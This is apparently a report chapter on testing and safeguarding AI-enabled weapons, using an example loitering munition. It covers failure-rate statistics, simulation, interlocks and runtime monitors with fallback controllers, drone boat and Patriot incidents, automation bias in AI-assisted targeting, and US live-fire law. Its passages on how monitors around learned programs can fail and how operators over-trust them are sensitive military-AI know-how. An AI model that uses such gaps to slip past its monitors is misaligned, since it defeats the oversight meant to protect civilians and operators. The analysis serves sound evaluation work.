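Testers withhold the last set because developers who can try a test repeatedly will eventually pass it. A classifier that errs once in 1,000 pictures has a 5% chance of classifying 2,995 pictures without a mistake. If developers build 20 such classifiers, try each on the shared test set and submit the best, the chance that at least one has a clean run is 64%, assuming that their errors are unrelated. Nobody has cheated and none of the classifiers is more accurate, but a clean run no longer supports the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. The bound is valid again if the developers get only one attempt at a set they have never seen.

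In practice, testers will want more than one independent test set. If they give developers the pictures the classifier failed on, developers can train on those pictures and pass the next test without fixing the general weakness. Testers could instead report only that the classifier had trouble with buses in heavy rain. According to the manual, the independent set should also grow over time, which gives testers fresh pictures for each new version.

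A secret test set can still have gaps. According to the guidebook, developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 percent of their data for testing, and may pass part of it to outside testers. If the original collection has no pictures of snow, the part set aside has none either. Manual 5000.101 requires the independent set to include unfamiliar examples, which can help fill such gaps. The set must also draw on existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning, and allow for faulty inputs.

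The overall score depends on the proportion of unfamiliar examples in the test set, which the manual does not fix. A classifier that is right on 99.9% of familiar pictures and 90% of unfamiliar ones scores about 99% if a tenth of the set is unfamiliar, but 95% if half of it is. Evaluators should report the scores for familiar and unfamiliar pictures separately.

### Combinations of conditions

A classifier may work in snow and in darkness but fail when it is both snowy and dark. Manual 5000.101 lists combinatorial testing among the techniques testers should use, and defines it as an attempt to test all possible interactions of a system's input parameters. Four conditions with three values each give 81 combinations. Many faults occur when just two conditions coincide, so testers can choose a much smaller set of combinations that includes every pair of values from different conditions.

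| Test | Ground | Light | Air | View of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Farmland | Noon | Clear | Front |
| 2 | Farmland | Dusk | Rain | Side |
| 3 | Farmland | Night | Smoke | Above |
| 4 | Town | Noon | Rain | Above |
| 5 | Town | Dusk | Smoke | Front |
| 6 | Town | Night | Clear | Side |
| 7 | Snow | Noon | Smoke | Side |
| 8 | Snow | Dusk | Clear | Above |
| 9 | Snow | Night | Rain | Front |

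These nine tests cover every pair of values, such as town with smoke or night with a side view, but only a third of the possible triples. For example, Test 9 covers snow at night in rain, but no test covers snow at night in smoke. Covering every triple requires at least 27 tests.

The same method can reveal gaps in a dataset. An evaluator could check the labels of the independent test set for each of the 81 combinations and find thousands of night pictures and thousands of snow pictures but none of snow at night. Manual 5000.101 suggests a measure of this kind, based on whether a dataset contains the combinations of features found where the weapon will operate.

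Covering every row does not show that the failure rate is low. If the classifier is right about one picture in each row, the testers know only that it was right about nine pictures. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in every row, they need 2,995 trials without a failure in each, or 26,955 in total. Like the analysis of training data, the method misses conditions that nobody thought to list, such as a ladder on the roof of a bus.

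### When conditions change

An error rate can also rise after testing even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 0.1% of pictures without snow and 4% of pictures with snow. If 5% of the test pictures show snow, its overall error rate is about 0.3%. If the army sends it north, where 60% of pictures show snow, the rate rises to about 2.4%.

Evaluators who recorded the results for snow separately could have predicted the increase. They could not have predicted the effect of a condition absent from the tests, such as a new model of bus or an enemy changing the appearance of his vehicles. The guidebook calls the resulting loss of performance "drift" and lists new missions, enemy reactions and general changes in the world among its causes. According to the guidebook, small changes in input can also cause large changes in a learned model's output, so performance may collapse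 suddenly instead of declining slowly.

To detect drift, engineers usually compare recent inputs with the data used in development. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to make timely detection possible. A self-driving truck can return with its recordings every evening. The example munition destroys its camera when it detonates, so engineers have only the data it transmits by radio, which jamming may block. According to the guidebook, monitoring may require equipment that no single mission needs. For the munition, this could mean a stronger transmitter that leaves less weight for the warhead or battery. Designers must decide whether to include it long before anyone knows whether drift will occur.

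### Simulation as evidence

Simulation can help make up for the shortage of trials. A computer can simulate 100,000 flights of the example munition over a town, in all kinds of weather, without endangering anyone. Manual 5000.101 calls for testers to use simulation for rare and dangerous conditions. The guidebook quotes a recommendation from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, to explore thousands of cases by simulation and then check a range of them in the real world.

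Before testers may rely on a simulation, it must go through verification (whether it works as its designers specified), validation (whether it matches reality closely enough for its purpose) and accreditation (an official's decision to accept it for a particular use). Validation is especially hard for learned models, because a virtual street that convinces a human viewer may have a texture that no real street has, and the network may react to it. The timing must match too. If the real camera delivers pictures a twentieth of a second later than the virtual one, a munition that always hits the right truck in simulation may steer towards the wrong place in flight. According to the guidebook, the most faithful simulation of the integrated weapon is therefore one that runs the actual software in real time, so the government must buy the rights to that software.

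The real-world comparison limits what a simulation can prove. Suppose the munition makes no mistakes in 100,000 independent simulated approaches, which puts its simulated failure rate below about 0.003%. Testers then repeat 40 of the approaches with a real munition that carries no warhead, and the outcome matches every time. By the zero-failure bound, the simulation could still be wrong for up to about 7% of approaches. Taken alone, these figures do not rule out a real failure rate of about 7%, and another million simulated approaches would not change that.

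Testers can learn more from each flight by comparing details as well as outcomes, such as the distance at which the classifier first recognised the truck and its confidence. This helps only in the conditions they flew in. The guidebook states that the available methods can't validate a simulation in regions where there are no live data and the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear. Testers often want a simulation for those very conditions.

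Simulation is more reliable for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a simulated munition attacks a bus at dusk in rain, testers can fly a real one in the same conditions to see whether it does the same, and they lose a day if the fault exists only in the simulation.

### The 2025 recommendations on testing

*Safe and Effective* (2025), written by Josh Wallin for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, bears on several of these problems. It makes eight recommendations to the Pentagon, four on research and development and four on testing.

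One proposal is that the department should supply testers and contractors with common, validated simulation tools, including shared models of environments and threats. This would reduce the cost of validation, because ten programs could pool their flights to check one virtual desert instead of ten. But the programs would also share any errors in it, so if the desert lacks a kind of shadow that confuses classifiers, all ten will miss the fault. Programs would still need some real trials of their own, and the common tool would need to be compared with them regularly.

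CNAS also wants program offices to keep revising their performance metrics with testers and operators, since technical measures may not match performance in the field. The classifier with 99.9% accuracy and as many false alarms as true ones is a good reason to do this. But an office that can revise its metrics after seeing the results can also choose ones that its system passes. Testers could prevent this by fixing the metrics before each use of the independent test set.

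Another proposal is to adapt range safety rules to uncrewed systems, which endanger people in different ways from crewed aircraft when they fail. Less restrictive rules could allow more trials, and the zero-failure bound shows how much evaluators need them. The case for relaxing the rules is stronger for an unarmed boat than for the example munition, which could still leave the range and hit someone.

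CNAS's recommendation on contracts may offer the most benefit for the effort involved. It would require contractors to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new concerns, so that testers do not encounter "hidden AI". Evaluators can't design a trial for a small network that discards pictures before they reach the classifier if they don't know the network is there. CNAS also asks for guidance that turns the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI into measures that testers can apply. This seems harder, because a principle such as "equitable" has no obvious equivalent in a target classifier.

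None of the recommendations specifies how many trials without a failure are enough, and programs may not have time to run them. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, said at the launch of the CNAS work that competition with China could lead to inadequate testing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He warned that troops would then discover on the battlefield that systems do not work as intended.

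Testing each weapon well may not be enough when several operate together. CNAS (2025) examined interactions between systems in a second report that May. Two munitions that had each passed every trial alone could attack the same missile launcher, and smoke from one explosion could hide the target from the other's classifier, which might then pick out a farmer's truck instead. An army with ten kinds of autonomous weapon has 45 pairs of different kinds to consider, but each program office normally has a budget to test only its own weapon.

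## Safeguards around the AI function: limits, monitors and human operators

Testing can't show that the example munition's classifier almost never errs, so engineers try to make the munition as a whole safer than its classifier. They surround the learned programs with simpler parts that limit the damage a wrong answer can do, and concentrate their proofs on those parts. This works only if the simpler parts are independent of the AI and engineers can define what the munition must not do in terms that a simple part can measure.

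### Arming interlocks

An interlock is a device that blocks a dangerous action until some physical condition holds. Fuzes had interlocks long before weapons had computers. MIL-STD-1316, the US standard for fuze safety, requires at least two independent safety features, released by different physical forces. In an artillery shell, the shock of firing can release one lock and the shell's spin the other. The example munition doesn't spin, so its designers might use the shock of launch for one lock and sustained airspeed for the other. The standard also requires the fuze to stay unarmed until the munition is a safe distance from the launcher, and allows a safety failure before arming begins in no more than one fuze in a million.

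Engineers can support a one-in-a-million failure rate for the two locks together, although they can't for the classifier. If each lock fails once in 1,000 times and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. About 3,000 failure-free trials of each lock would support the 1-in-1,000 figure, and springs and pressure switches are cheap to test. The weak assumption is that the failures are independent, as it was for software written by separate teams. For example, a single wire that can release both locks would invalidate the calculation.

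The learned programs must also be unable to release the locks. If the fuze takes its airspeed reading from the flight computer, a fault in that computer could report 40 metres a second while the munition is still in its crate. Giving the fuze its own small pressure sensor avoids this. Designers can safely let the classifier withhold detonation, but not cause it.

Interlocks mainly protect the people who store, carry and launch the munition. Both locks have opened by the time the munition is circling two kilometres away, and no fuze can distinguish a bus from a tank. Engineers can add hand-written limits for that part of the flight, such as a boundary on a map or a time after which the warhead disarms. In the earlier example of ten false alarms among 10,000 civilian vehicles, a boundary containing only 200 of those vehicles would reduce the expected number of false alarms to 0.2, with no improvement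 in the classifier.

### Keeping critical code separate

A boundary rule cannot be relied on if a fault elsewhere in the software can overwrite the map it uses. Code isolation separates safety-critical software from the rest so that faults in one part do not spread. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing autonomous systems cites flight control as an example of software to isolate, and recommends separate development environments for critical and noncritical code. Testers can then check changes to critical code thoroughly and other changes more lightly.

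The guidebook presents isolation mostly as a way to save time. Suppose the example munition gets 20 software updates a year, and 16 of them affect only the video recorder and the operator's menus. Without isolation, all 20 need the full set of tests, because testers can't rule out that a new menu slows the computer enough to delay an abort command. Isolation reduces that number to four. These savings depend on the barrier working, so evaluators must test it first. They would try to make the recorder use up all its memory and processing time, and check that the navigation program runs as before. According to the guidebook, isolation costs more at the start and needs a modular design to give its full benefit, so it is hard to add to a finished weapon.

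Isolation also doesn't help if engineers put a program on the wrong side of the barrier. For example, if they treat the small model that filters the classifier's pictures as noncritical, an update to it might get only the light check. Isolation doesn't stop bad data from crossing by an approved route either. The classifier has to send the target's position to the navigation program, and even a perfect barrier will let a wrong position through.

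### Monitors and fallback controllers

Runtime assurance guards against bad commands from a program that engineers do not trust. A simpler, trusted monitor tracks the munition's state, and a fallback controller takes over when the learned navigation program is about to break a safety limit. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes the arrangement as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same response. The wrapper accepts any algorithm that fits its interface, which is a large advantage for learned software because engineers can retrain the navigation program without proving the wrapper again, provided the aircraft and its limits stay the same.

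Evaluators need a different proof for each part. The monitor must receive accurate measurements, preferably from sensors the navigation program doesn't control, and must finish its calculation in time. The switching condition must leave enough room for recovery whenever the monitor does not intervene, including the interval before its next check. The fallback controller must keep the munition inside the limit from every state in which it could take over, in the worst permitted wind and with the heaviest permitted load. The navigation program needs no such proof for this limit, but it must still work well enough to complete the mission.

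Suppose the example munition must stay at least 100 metres above the ground while it searches, and is descending at 20 metres a second. The monitor and controls together take up to half a second to respond. The fallback controller then needs four seconds to level off, and the altimeter may read up to 10 metres too high. If the munition slows its descent evenly, its average rate during the recovery is half its initial rate. The lowest safe switching altitude is

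h = h_min + v·d + ½·v·T + e

where h_min is the minimum altitude, v the rate of descent, d the delay, T the recovery time and e the altimeter error. That gives 100 + 10 + 40 + 10, or 160 metres on the altimeter.

The switching altitude rises quickly with the rate of descent, because a faster descent also takes longer to stop. The figures in the table are for a fallback controller that can slow the descent by 5 metres per second every second.

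| Rate of descent | Height lost in the delay | Height lost in the recovery | Switching altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 125 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 40 m | 160 m |
| 30 m/s | 15 m | 90 m | 215 m |

The calculation optimistically assumes that the descent does not get steeper during the half-second delay. If the navigation program can increase the descent rate by 2.5 metres a second in that time, the safe switching altitude rises from 160 to about 171 metres. The monitor therefore has to allow for the worst command the navigation program could give, rather than its current command. The safe altitude also depends on the hardware. If a heavier warhead lengthens the recovery from four seconds to six, a munition that still switches at 160 metres could sink to 80 metres.

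An engineer could avoid this arithmetic by switching at 300 metres, but the munition would then be unable to search below low cloud, and soldiers might look for a way to turn the monitor off. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system had the same problem. It takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Its designers ranked their goals as do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions, in that order. The Air Force has used it since 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. This is good evidence that a monitor and fallback can work when the limit is physical, such as the height of a hill.

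A limit for the attack itself is harder to define. The munition has to go below 100 metres to hit anything, so the monitor must lift the altitude limit just when a mistake would do the most harm. The monitor can still check that the dive is inside the approved area and that the operator's approval is current. It can't check that the object is a tank without its own way to recognise tanks, probably another classifier. Simple measurements can help a little. A rule that breaks off any attack on an object longer than 11 metres would spare most full-sized buses, but not minibuses, and the munition would need a reliable way to measure length.

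The guidebook overstates the case when it says runtime assurance lets testers explore complex behaviour "without the risk of catastrophic failures", since it also says that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. It adds that anomaly detection may use machine learning. A learned detector might give useful early warnings, but it can't serve as the trusted part of the system, because evaluators would then have to prove the same things about it as about the navigation program.

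### The X-62A flights

The best-known flights of AI inside such limits used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that its computers can imitate other aircraft. The Air Force's Test Pilot School flew it for Air Combat Evolution, a program of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. AI agents, several of which had learned by trial and error in simulators, first controlled the aircraft in December 2022. By September 2023, the team had made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to DARPA's April 2024 announcement.

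In September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The agents had to follow the same training rules as human pilots. The X-62A's simulation system can disconnect and return control to a safety pilot when the aircraft exceeds its flight limits. Safety pilots on board could also switch the AI off at any time, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights.

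The flights show that engineers can put a learned controller into a fast aircraft, flying near another aircraft, with acceptable risk to the people on board. They give much weaker evidence that the agents were safe on their own. Even if no safety pilot had taken over on any of the 21 flights, the zero-failure bound would show only that the takeover rate was below about 13% per flight, and the software changed so much between flights that the trials did not test one unchanged controller. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 would also not apply to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

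Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A under AI control in May 2024. Under the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, autonomy software can progress from simulation to a small uncrewed aircraft such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then to a complex fighter such as the X-62A, and only then to the aircraft it will finally control. Two prototype uncrewed fighters, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025, and by early 2026 the Air Force was installing mission autonomy software on them. These aircraft cannot carry a safety pilot, so a monitor, a fallback controller and a remote operator have to do that pilot's job.

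### What counts as a safe state

A fallback controller has to put the vehicle into a safer state than the one it is leaving. A factory robot can usually just stop, but a vehicle that stops can create a new hazard, as several US Navy drone boats did in May 2025.

The Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported that boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to the excerpt in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at more than a dozen, so the fault may not have stopped all 30. The idle boats were a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews worked through the night until 9 a.m. to tow them to shore.

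Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately. The Navy maintained that it had handled the exercise safely. According to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril replied that several boats had to be towed because of a software fault, that engineers fixed the fault before testing resumed, and that large integration exercises are the right place to find such problems. The company also described the reported failures as a small part of thousands of tests a year. Its chief executive told Semafor that critics were reacting to a company that disrupts its industry. These replies reasonably defend testing often and accepting failures, but they don't address whether idling was a safe response.

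Idling may well have been better than moving on inputs the boats couldn't use, since they might have hit something. But it left other people to deal with the danger. Many boats also idled at once because they ran the same software. A support boat that needs 40 minutes for each tow can deal with one stalled drone fairly easily, but twelve would take it eight hours. Evaluators who had watched only one boat stop safely would have missed this problem.

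Two accidents in Navy tests later that summer show how a stopped boat can become dangerous. The Japan Times (2025) reported that a drone boat stalled unexpectedly off California in July, and another drone hit its side and vaulted over its deck while officials tried to fix a software glitch. Weeks earlier, according to TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures combined with human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software.

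Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, which appears to cover the same towing test, describes support vessels pulling drones whose engines were in neutral and whose autonomy software was off. Nobody was supposed to enable the software until the boats were far enough out to sea. This safeguard was a procedure, which the Pentagon ranks as the weakest kind. A physical switch that disconnects the throttle whenever a tow line is attached would have protected the captain even if someone enabled the software early.

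A stationary vehicle can also fall into enemy hands. According to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*, an underwater drone that Iran claimed to have captured near the Strait of Hormuz in September 2026 was already "dead in the water" beforehand. Stopping might be safest for nearby ships but bad for a military that wants to protect its equipment.

The example munition can't stop in the air, and each of its possible fallbacks could hurt someone.

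| Fallback | What it helps to avoid | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Climb and circle | Attacking the wrong object | The battery runs out over a town |
| Return to the launcher | Leaving explosives among civilians | A faulty munition reaches its own crew |
| Crash in an empty area chosen in advance | Injuring the crew or residents | The navigation fault sends it somewhere else |
| Disarm and cut the motor | Flying on out of control | It falls on someone and leaves an unexploded warhead |
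| Detonate in the air | Leaving a live warhead on the ground | Fragments hit people below |

A sensible design might use several of these in order. The munition could circle for a minute in case the radio link returns, then fly to the empty area using a simple backup navigator. If the area is 10 kilometres away and the munition flies at 25 metres a second, the flight takes 400 seconds, or 667 seconds (just over 11 minutes) into a headwind of 10 metres a second. The monitor therefore needs another switching condition based on battery charge. It must end the search while the battery can still supply the minute of circling, the 11 minutes of flight and some margin, even if the munition has just found a target.

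An enemy can also exploit the fallback. If the munition always breaks off its attack when it loses the radio link, a cheap jammer will protect a tank as well as an interceptor would. Commanders may ask for a version that continues its attack when jammed, but then an operator who notices a school bus near the target can't call off the attack. Testing can measure both effects, but a commander or senior official has to decide which version to use.

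The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 uses the term "safer modes", which is more accurate than "safe state". It requires test organisations to support automated alert or disengage systems for weapons in service, and the ability to return to a safer mode or an earlier software version when performance becomes a problem. Companies have started to demonstrate such responses. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* describes a 2026 trial in which a 368-ton ship carried out emergency responses to system failures while people on shore monitored it. But the companies supplied that account, and the demonstration lasted about three and a half hours.

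### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

When a monitor can't detect a mistake, designers often rely on a person to catch it. The Patriot shootdowns show how that safeguard can fail. Patriot is an air-defence missile system whose computer classifies radar tracks by features such as speed, altitude and flight path. In automatic mode, it fires at a track classified as a threat unless an operator stops it. In semi-automatic mode, the operator must approve the launch.

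On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot battery's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew fired a missile, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in May 2004.

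The board found the classification criteria too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles used anywhere in the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and a jet descending towards its base could match them. The battery also sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew. A second, unencrypted mode of the same identification system might have provided another check, but the battery had no codes loaded for it.

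The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft in the area. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats. It had not prepared them for the specific threats in Iraq or taught them to identify false alarms.

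The operators were therefore not an independent safeguard, because the missile symbol and the lack of a reply that they could see both came from the system they were supposed to check. A more careful crew with the same screen might well have fired too. A link to other radars, narrower criteria or a few more minutes would probably have helped more than telling the crew to be careful.

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had again misidentified a friendly jet as an enemy missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes an officer who saw an apparent missile and ordered launchers to be made ready, but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready. On that account, the operators misunderstood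 what their command would do and did not deliberately decide to attack.

In January 2005, a Defense Science Board task force reported that Patriot had identified friendly aircraft poorly, that crews lacked information from other sensors, and that the system's operating methods relied heavily on automation, with operators trained to trust the software. Those methods suited a heavy missile attack, but in the 2003 war Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles, nearly half the number of real ones it engaged. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

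### Measuring the operator

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 requires operational testers to collect evidence that would have exposed some of these problems. They must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent an unintended outcome. Other measures cover how often the system performs unintended tasks, how quickly it responds to users, and whether users have adequate instructions. The test strategy must include a plan for evaluating people and machine as a team, and methods can include physiological measurements of operators.

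For the example munition, testers could pause a trial and ask the operator what the munition will do next. They could measure recognition and reaction by inserting a false target into the video and recording whether the operator aborts, how long the operator takes to do so, and how much of the dive is left.

The manual sets no pass marks for any of this. Under the manual, testers also evaluate the "existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", which could reward misplaced confidence like that of Patriot's operators. Testers should instead compare operators' confidence with the classifier's accuracy, and check whether operators trust the classifier less in the conditions where it makes more mistakes.

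To count the operator as a safeguard, a program needs an estimate of the share of errors the operator catches. If the classifier proposes a wrong target once in 1,000 times and the operator rejects 70% of the wrong proposals, the combined error rate is 0.3 in 1,000. To reduce it to 1 in 10,000, the operator must reject 90%. By the zero-failure bound, testers can support the 90% figure by inserting 29 errors, provided operators catch all of them.

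Operators who expect an error every few minutes will behave differently from operators who have watched a classifier get everything right for a week. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If testers insert an error in 1% of proposals, a test with 29 errors needs 2,900 proposals. At a minute each, that is about 48 hours of watching, which testers should divide among several operators. Errors would still be ten times more common in the test than in the classifier's normal output.

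### Over-reliance and the pace of targeting

Over-reliance, or automation bias, is a tendency to accept what a machine reports instead of looking for other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. All of them had the same instruments, and some also had an automated aid that usually announced important events. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. The students had nothing at stake, so the exact figures won't carry over to soldiers. But the experiment shows that a person can become a worse monitor because a usually reliable machine is doing the same job.

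The 2026 US campaign against Iran has raised this concern on a much larger scale. War on the Rocks, a defence policy publication, reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The article argues that operators may defer too much to fluent recommendations with precise coordinates.

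These numbers are alarming but do not show how carefully people checked the targets. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. One team reviewing them all could hardly have checked any properly, but 50 teams sharing the work would have had more than an hour for each. Officers may also have reviewed some of the targets long before the campaign. To judge whether over-reliance caused errors, an evaluator would need to know how many people reviewed each target, how long they took, what independent intelligence they had, and how often they rejected a target. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the software was excellent or that nobody was really checking.

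The pace of decisions could still become too fast for any plausible number of staff. According to War on the Rocks, intelligence officials have set a goal of making 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour with Maven. If each decision needs ten minutes of a team's attention, about 167 teams would have to work at the same time. A planner could instead cut the review to one minute and need only about 17 teams, with a human still formally approving every target.

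Imperfect supervision is arguably much better than none. War on the Rocks cites 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in which Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, while human analysts managed 84%. The figures are two years old and the software may have improved. At 60% accuracy, a system would make 400 errors in 1,000 identifications. A reviewer who caught 84% of those errors would leave 64. If over-reliance on the system halved the share caught to 42%, 232 errors would remain, still far fewer than the 400 without review. The reviewer would also reject some correct identifications, which testers would have to count too.

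Operators can also use knowledge that the machine lacks. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. The Patriot crew had no such independent knowledge to check their system against. One case can't show how often operators catch errors, but it suggests that information from outside the system helps them do so.

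The design can also determine what happens when the operator is busy, confused or asleep. If the example munition attacks unless someone objects, every error the operator misses becomes a strike, whereas a munition that needs approval will usually keep circling. Requiring approval gives the operator more protection against a surprise launch like the one Scharre describes, but it does little if the operator approves everything. Evaluators can test for that habit by inserting obviously wrong proposals, such as an attack on the operator's own launch site, and counting how many the operator approves.

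## How safety evaluation fits with live-fire testing

In a live-fire test, the example munition carries a live warhead and dives at a real truck. Engineers can judge the warhead's effect from the wreck and use the flight recordings to check whether the munition attacked the truck its operator had approved. US law requires the Pentagon to test the lethality of many such weapons before buying them in large numbers, but it does not require evidence about mistaken attacks. Safety engineers therefore have to add their own measurements to a test that others planned to measure lethality.

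### The live-fire law

Congress passed the live-fire law, now section 4172 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, in 1986. It bars a program from going beyond small early batches of a weapon, known as low-rate initial production, until testers have completed realistic tests and the Secretary of Defense has reported the results to Congress. Testing must start early enough for engineers to correct any design fault before production grows, and each program pays for its own tests. The U.S. Code's *Major systems and munitions programs*, an online copy last checked for updates on 12 August 2026, contains the same production rule.

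| | Survivability | Lethality |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Vehicles, weapon platforms and conventional weapon systems that are "major systems" and have features to protect their users in combat, plus anything else the Secretary designates | Missile programs, and munitions programs that are major systems or plan to buy more than 1,000,000 rounds |
| What testers do | Fire the munitions an enemy would probably use, or similar ones, at the system | Fire the munition or missile at appropriate targets |
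| What must be "configured for combat" | The system under attack | The target |

"Major system" is a category defined elsewhere in Title 10, mainly for expensive programs. "Configured for combat" means carrying all the fuel, explosives and other dangerous materials that would normally be on board. Testers therefore can't remove a tank's ammunition before they shoot at it. Removing it would save the tank, but the test wouldn't show the effects of burning ammunition, which is one of the things that kills crews.

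News reports use "live-fire test" more loosely, for almost any firing of a real weapon. Defense Daily's *YFQ-44A Fired AMRAAM In Recent Test In Mojave Desert* reports a US Air Force announcement in July 2026 that a YFQ-44A, one of its prototype uncrewed fighters, had fired an air-to-air missile at a "digital target" over the desert. The Air Force also said that a human makes every decision to release a weapon. Such a shot can show that the missile leaves the aircraft safely and that the release procedure works, but it would not meet the law's definition of a lethality test because it can't show what the missile does to an aircraft full of fuel.

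The law doesn't define "missile program", so it's unclear whether the example munition counts as a missile. Suppose the army plans to buy 5,000 and the program is too cheap to be a major system. If the weapon counts as a missile, the law requires lethality testing, because it sets no minimum size for missile programs. If it counts only as a munition, the law doesn't require the testing, because 5,000 is far below the million-round threshold. A guided weapon with a motor and a warhead sounds like a missile, but an official who wanted to avoid the test could argue otherwise.

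Upgrades also need testing if the Secretary determines that they are likely to affect survivability or lethality significantly. This requirement could apply to retraining. If a new classifier makes the munition aim at a truck's cab instead of its engine, the same warhead may do quite different damage. Officials who think of lethality as a property of the warhead could easily overlook this effect.

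The Secretary may waive the tests after finding them both unreasonably expensive and impractical. The Secretary must certify this to Congress, normally before full development begins, and explain how the Pentagon will evaluate the weapon instead. For a vehicle or platform, testers may be allowed to fire at separate components and add design analysis, simulation and combat data. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98 requires the program manager to estimate the cost of both the full test and the substitute, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to judge whether the substitute is adequate. A waiver is easiest to defend for a ship or large aircraft that the test might destroy. It would be hard to defend for the example munition, which destroys itself in normal use and can be fired at an old army truck.

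The law restricts production more than use. If the Pentagon decides to use a weapon in operations before the formal decision to produce it, the Secretary must report to Congress on the state of testing "as soon as practicable" afterwards. Soldiers could therefore fire the example munition in combat before its live-fire tests are complete. In time of war or mobilisation, the President may also suspend any part of the law.

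### Does an uncrewed platform count?

The survivability requirement applies to a major system only if it "includes features designed to provide some degree of protection to users in combat". The YFQ-44A carries no pilot, so it doesn't need an ejection seat or cockpit armour. A contractor could argue that the law therefore doesn't require live-fire survivability testing for the aircraft.

One reply is that the law refers to "users", not "crew" or "occupants", and a person who controls an aircraft from the ground is using it. If the program buys an armoured control station as part of the system, the system has a feature that protects a user. An uncrewed truck with an armoured compartment for wounded soldiers would probably qualify too.

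The condition would exclude almost nothing if the whole aircraft counted as a protective feature because it goes into danger in place of a pilot. By that reasoning, a long-range gun would also count, since it keeps its user away from the enemy.

Other parts of the law favour a narrow reading. Survivability tests must focus mainly on potential casualties among users, which makes little sense for an aircraft with nobody in or near it. In 2008 Congress also let the Secretary designate any other system, which would hardly have been necessary if the original definition already covered everything. An uncrewed platform therefore seems to count only if some part of the system physically protects its users or the Secretary designates it. The missiles it carries may need lethality testing either way.

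Pentagon policy mostly avoids the problem. Instruction 5000.98 applies live-fire testing to any system that can "degrade, disable, deceive, or destroy forces or missions" and is critical to the department's operations. An uncrewed fighter clearly fits, whether or not it protects anyone, but an unarmed supply truck might not. The instruction is a weaker safeguard than the law because the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

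Live-fire testing of uncrewed platforms is important for safety even though nobody is inside. The pilot of a damaged aircraft can try to steer away from a town. If a fragment breaks one of the cameras that feed a learned navigation program, the program may receive images unlike anything in its training data and continue to navigate by them. The munition or aircraft could then endanger people far from the fighting, and engineers may not discover this problem until someone deliberately damages one.

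### Destroying the target and sparing everyone else

Live-fire testers measure destruction and survival, while safety evaluators look for harm to people or things that the weapon should have spared. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 partly separates these jobs. System safety appears in its paragraph on operational testing but not in paragraph 3.4, on live-fire testing. The safety strategy for "AI critical functions" still belongs in the same planning document as both kinds of test.

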